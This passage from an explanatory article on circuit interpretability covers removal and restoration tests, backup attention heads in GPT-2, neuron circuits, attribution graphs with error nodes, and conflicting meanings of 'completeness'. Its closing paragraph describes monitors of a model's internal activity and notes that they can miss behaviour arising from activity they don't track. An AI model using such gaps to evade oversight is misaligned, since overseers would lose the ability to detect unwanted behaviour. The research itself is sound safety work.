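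- OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)
- AND: max(0, *x* − 1)
- Sum: max(0, *x*)

Each head outputs 1 when on and 0 when off, except that the second head outputs 1.5 in the sum.

| Heads that are on | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A removal test starts in the top row and switches one head off. For OR, the output stays at 1 whichever head the auditor removes, so the test detects neither. For AND, removing either head drops the output to 0, so the test detects both.

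A restoration test starts in the bottom row and switches one head on. It detects both heads in OR, because either is enough to raise the output to 1, but neither head in AND. Both tests detect both heads in the sum.

Some search methods do slightly better than this. A greedy search makes each removal permanent if it has little effect. In the OR case, it removes the first head it tries, which makes the second essential, so it reports only the second. Which head that is depends on the search order, as with the minimal explanations that a verifier produces. Methods that learn which connections to mask also find one of the two heads, depending on their starting values. Methods that estimate each effect from gradients, with everything else left on, find neither.

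### Combining removal and restoration

Chen and colleagues run both tests on every connection and add the effects. They also sort the connections by comparing a circuit found by removal with one found by restoration. A connection that only removal finds belongs to an AND, one that only restoration finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find belongs to a sum. The two circuits need about the same number of connections, because otherwise the larger one includes weak parts of sums that the smaller one misses, and the method misclassifies them.

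They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the indirect-object sentences, choosing a later year to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and matching words such as "girls" and "themselves". Removing a combined circuit hurt the model's performance noticeably more than removing a circuit of the same size found by removal tests alone. The difference was largest for the gradient method, as expected, because it otherwise misses every OR.

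They also extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. The table shows how much the combined method reduced the average number of disagreements on the indirect-object task.

| Connections in the circuit | Greedy search | Gradient estimates | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

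This fits the theory, because a method that keeps an arbitrary half of each OR should vary from run to run. But stability is weak evidence of completeness. The gradient method varied least of the three, even though it consistently leaves out both halves when used with removal tests.

The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the usual ones when run alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical. They measure completeness by the damage from removing the circuit, which has the same weakness as the leftover score. They prove that the smallest circuit with the best score on this measure needs every connection of each OR and each sum, but only one connection from each AND.

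The three categories also don't cover suppression. In the lending example, removing the debt raises the score, but restoring it without any income changes nothing. Because only removing the debt changes the score, the sorting rule would label it as part of an AND, even though it suppresses the score. An auditor can avoid this mistake by recording whether each removal raises or lowers the score.

### Backup heads

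The circuit for indirect objects contains a case of redundant influence. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads copied the right name instead. The team selected the eight heads with the most influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers.

In the intact model, four of these eight heads resemble the regular name movers, two copy both names equally, one mainly copies the first mention of the repeated name, and the last seems to copy the subject of each clause. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

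Unlike the heads in the simple OR, which are both fully on from the start, a backup head changes its behaviour when the name movers fail. A restoration test may therefore underestimate its effect, because the restored value comes from a run in which the name movers were working and the backup did little.

Whether an explanation should include the backups depends on its purpose. The backups contribute little to the answer in the intact model, so someone who wants to know what produced that answer could reasonably leave most of them out. But a developer who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about them, because removing only the regular name movers would barely affect it.

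Further training can also turn a backup into a regular component. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on more indirect-object sentences. After three passes through the data, one backup head behaved like a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the score rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The model's logit difference rose to 11.56. A newly extracted circuit reached 11.50, 2.2 of which came from components outside the original circuit. An auditor who approved the old circuit would have to test it again after such an update.

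The circuit can also be poor at explaining the model's behavior on sentences with a different pattern. Wang and colleagues inserted a second mention of the right name, as in "Mary had a good day", before the final sentence. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. Some of the heads that normally respond to the repeated "John" also responded to the repeated "Mary", a behavior the original analysis had not covered.

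### Circuits of individual neurons

An attention head is a large unit, and much of what it does may be unrelated to the task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from individual neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "have" instead of "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

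The researchers gave each neuron an attribution score, kept the highest-scoring ones and ablated the rest by setting them to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. These neurons alone produced almost the full preference for the right verb form, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Circuits were about 100 times smaller when the researchers measured the activity of neurons inside an MLP layer instead of the layer's output, which mixes those neurons together.

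A leftover score near zero is good evidence against backups among the other neurons, since any backup could have taken over during the test. It can't show that the list includes every neuron the task needs, but the near-perfect result for the circuit alone makes a large omission unlikely. The evidence comes from short sentences built from four patterns, with 40 test pairs per pattern. The baseline comes from ablating all units of the kind under study, so if the circuit consists of MLP neurons, the leftover score excludes anything that attention heads can do without any MLP neurons.

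The paper also uses "completeness" for the sum property of its attribution scores, so the word has two unrelated meanings within the same study.

### When 75 circuits all seem necessary

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence. For example, after seeing A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, a model should predict D. The researchers extracted three circuits per model for each of five word groups, which were four frequency ranges and a mixed control group.

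With the circuit removed, the model's accuracy was 0 percent in 69 of 75 cases. In the other six, the model got at most one of 225 test sequences right. Removing a connection meant replacing the information it carried with the information from a sequence whose repeated part had been randomized.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this result necessity, which is a more accurate term than completeness. The result shows that each circuit contains something the model needs, but not that it contains everything the model uses. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from the same frequency range shared only about 38 percent of the connections that appeared in either. If the two were the same size, each contained about 56 percent of the other's connections. They couldn't both be complete, yet removing either one reduced accuracy to about zero.

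The circuits probably pass because they share an indispensable core. In the four larger models, connections found in the circuits for most word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Connections found for only one group achieved nothing alone, but they helped with every group almost equally when added to the connections common to all groups. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks among many interchangeable circuits. They recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

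Accuracy is also a coarse measure. A model can give the right word far more probability than chance and still get every test sequence wrong, so 0 percent accuracy doesn't mean a leftover score of 0. Removing enough connections might also destroy the ability, regardless of which ones are removed. The circuits in the smallest model contained about 31 percent of all its connections. As with edited photographs, an auditor should remove random sets of the same size for comparison.

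The same study shows how influence from outside a circuit can affect a test of it. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. An auditor who reads that a circuit works alone therefore needs to check exactly what the researchers switched off.

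In research on image models, "completeness" can have yet another meaning. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) use it in *Granular Concept Circuits* to require that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. The table compares the meanings.

| Work | Name of the measure | What it measures | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Incompleteness score | Gap between circuit and model after the same removals | 0 for every set removed |
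| Chen and colleagues | Completeness | Damage to the model when the circuit is removed | As much as possible |
| Arora and colleagues | Completeness | Share of the behaviour left without the circuit | 0 |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Necessity | Accuracy left without the circuit | 0 percent |
| Kwon and colleagues | Completeness | Whether every part of the circuit is needed | Every part is needed |

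### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers replace them with learned units called features, which are easier to interpret. The replacement is imperfect, and in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explicitly show what it leaves out. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLP layers using only a few active features at a time. They then drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output for one prompt.

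One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters, to the answer.

The features don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so the method adds the difference back at each point as an error node. With these nodes included and the model's attention held fixed, the graph computes exactly the same output as the original model. This match isn't evidence that the features explain the output, because the error nodes would make up the difference even if the features were poor.

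Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a reader can see how strongly the unexplained part affected later steps, but not what caused it. Suppose a feature receives 6 units of input from other features, 1 directly from the words of the prompt and 3 from error nodes. Then 30 percent of its input is unexplained, and any earlier word could be responsible for it.

Two published figures give an idea of how much features leave out. Without error nodes, the largest feature-based replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easier text would probably give a higher figure. Simplifying the graphs for readers typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour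 they explain by 20 percent. Neither figure measures the share of an output that passes through error nodes, which varies between graphs.

The graphs also omit some influence without recording it as error. They hold fixed how much attention the model pays to each word, so they show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. In the "DAG" example, the word "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph would not show.

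The team checked the graphs by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether other features and the output changed as predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. Such tests can confirm that a path exists but can't find paths through features missing from the graph.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed these graphs, has since changed its priorities, as Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Its main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. By December 2026, it had moved much of its effort to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

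Lindsey says models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. This is one reason the team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A monitor that reliably detects one kind of unwanted behaviour can be useful without a complete account of the model. But when it detects nothing, the behaviour may still arise from activity it doesn't track.
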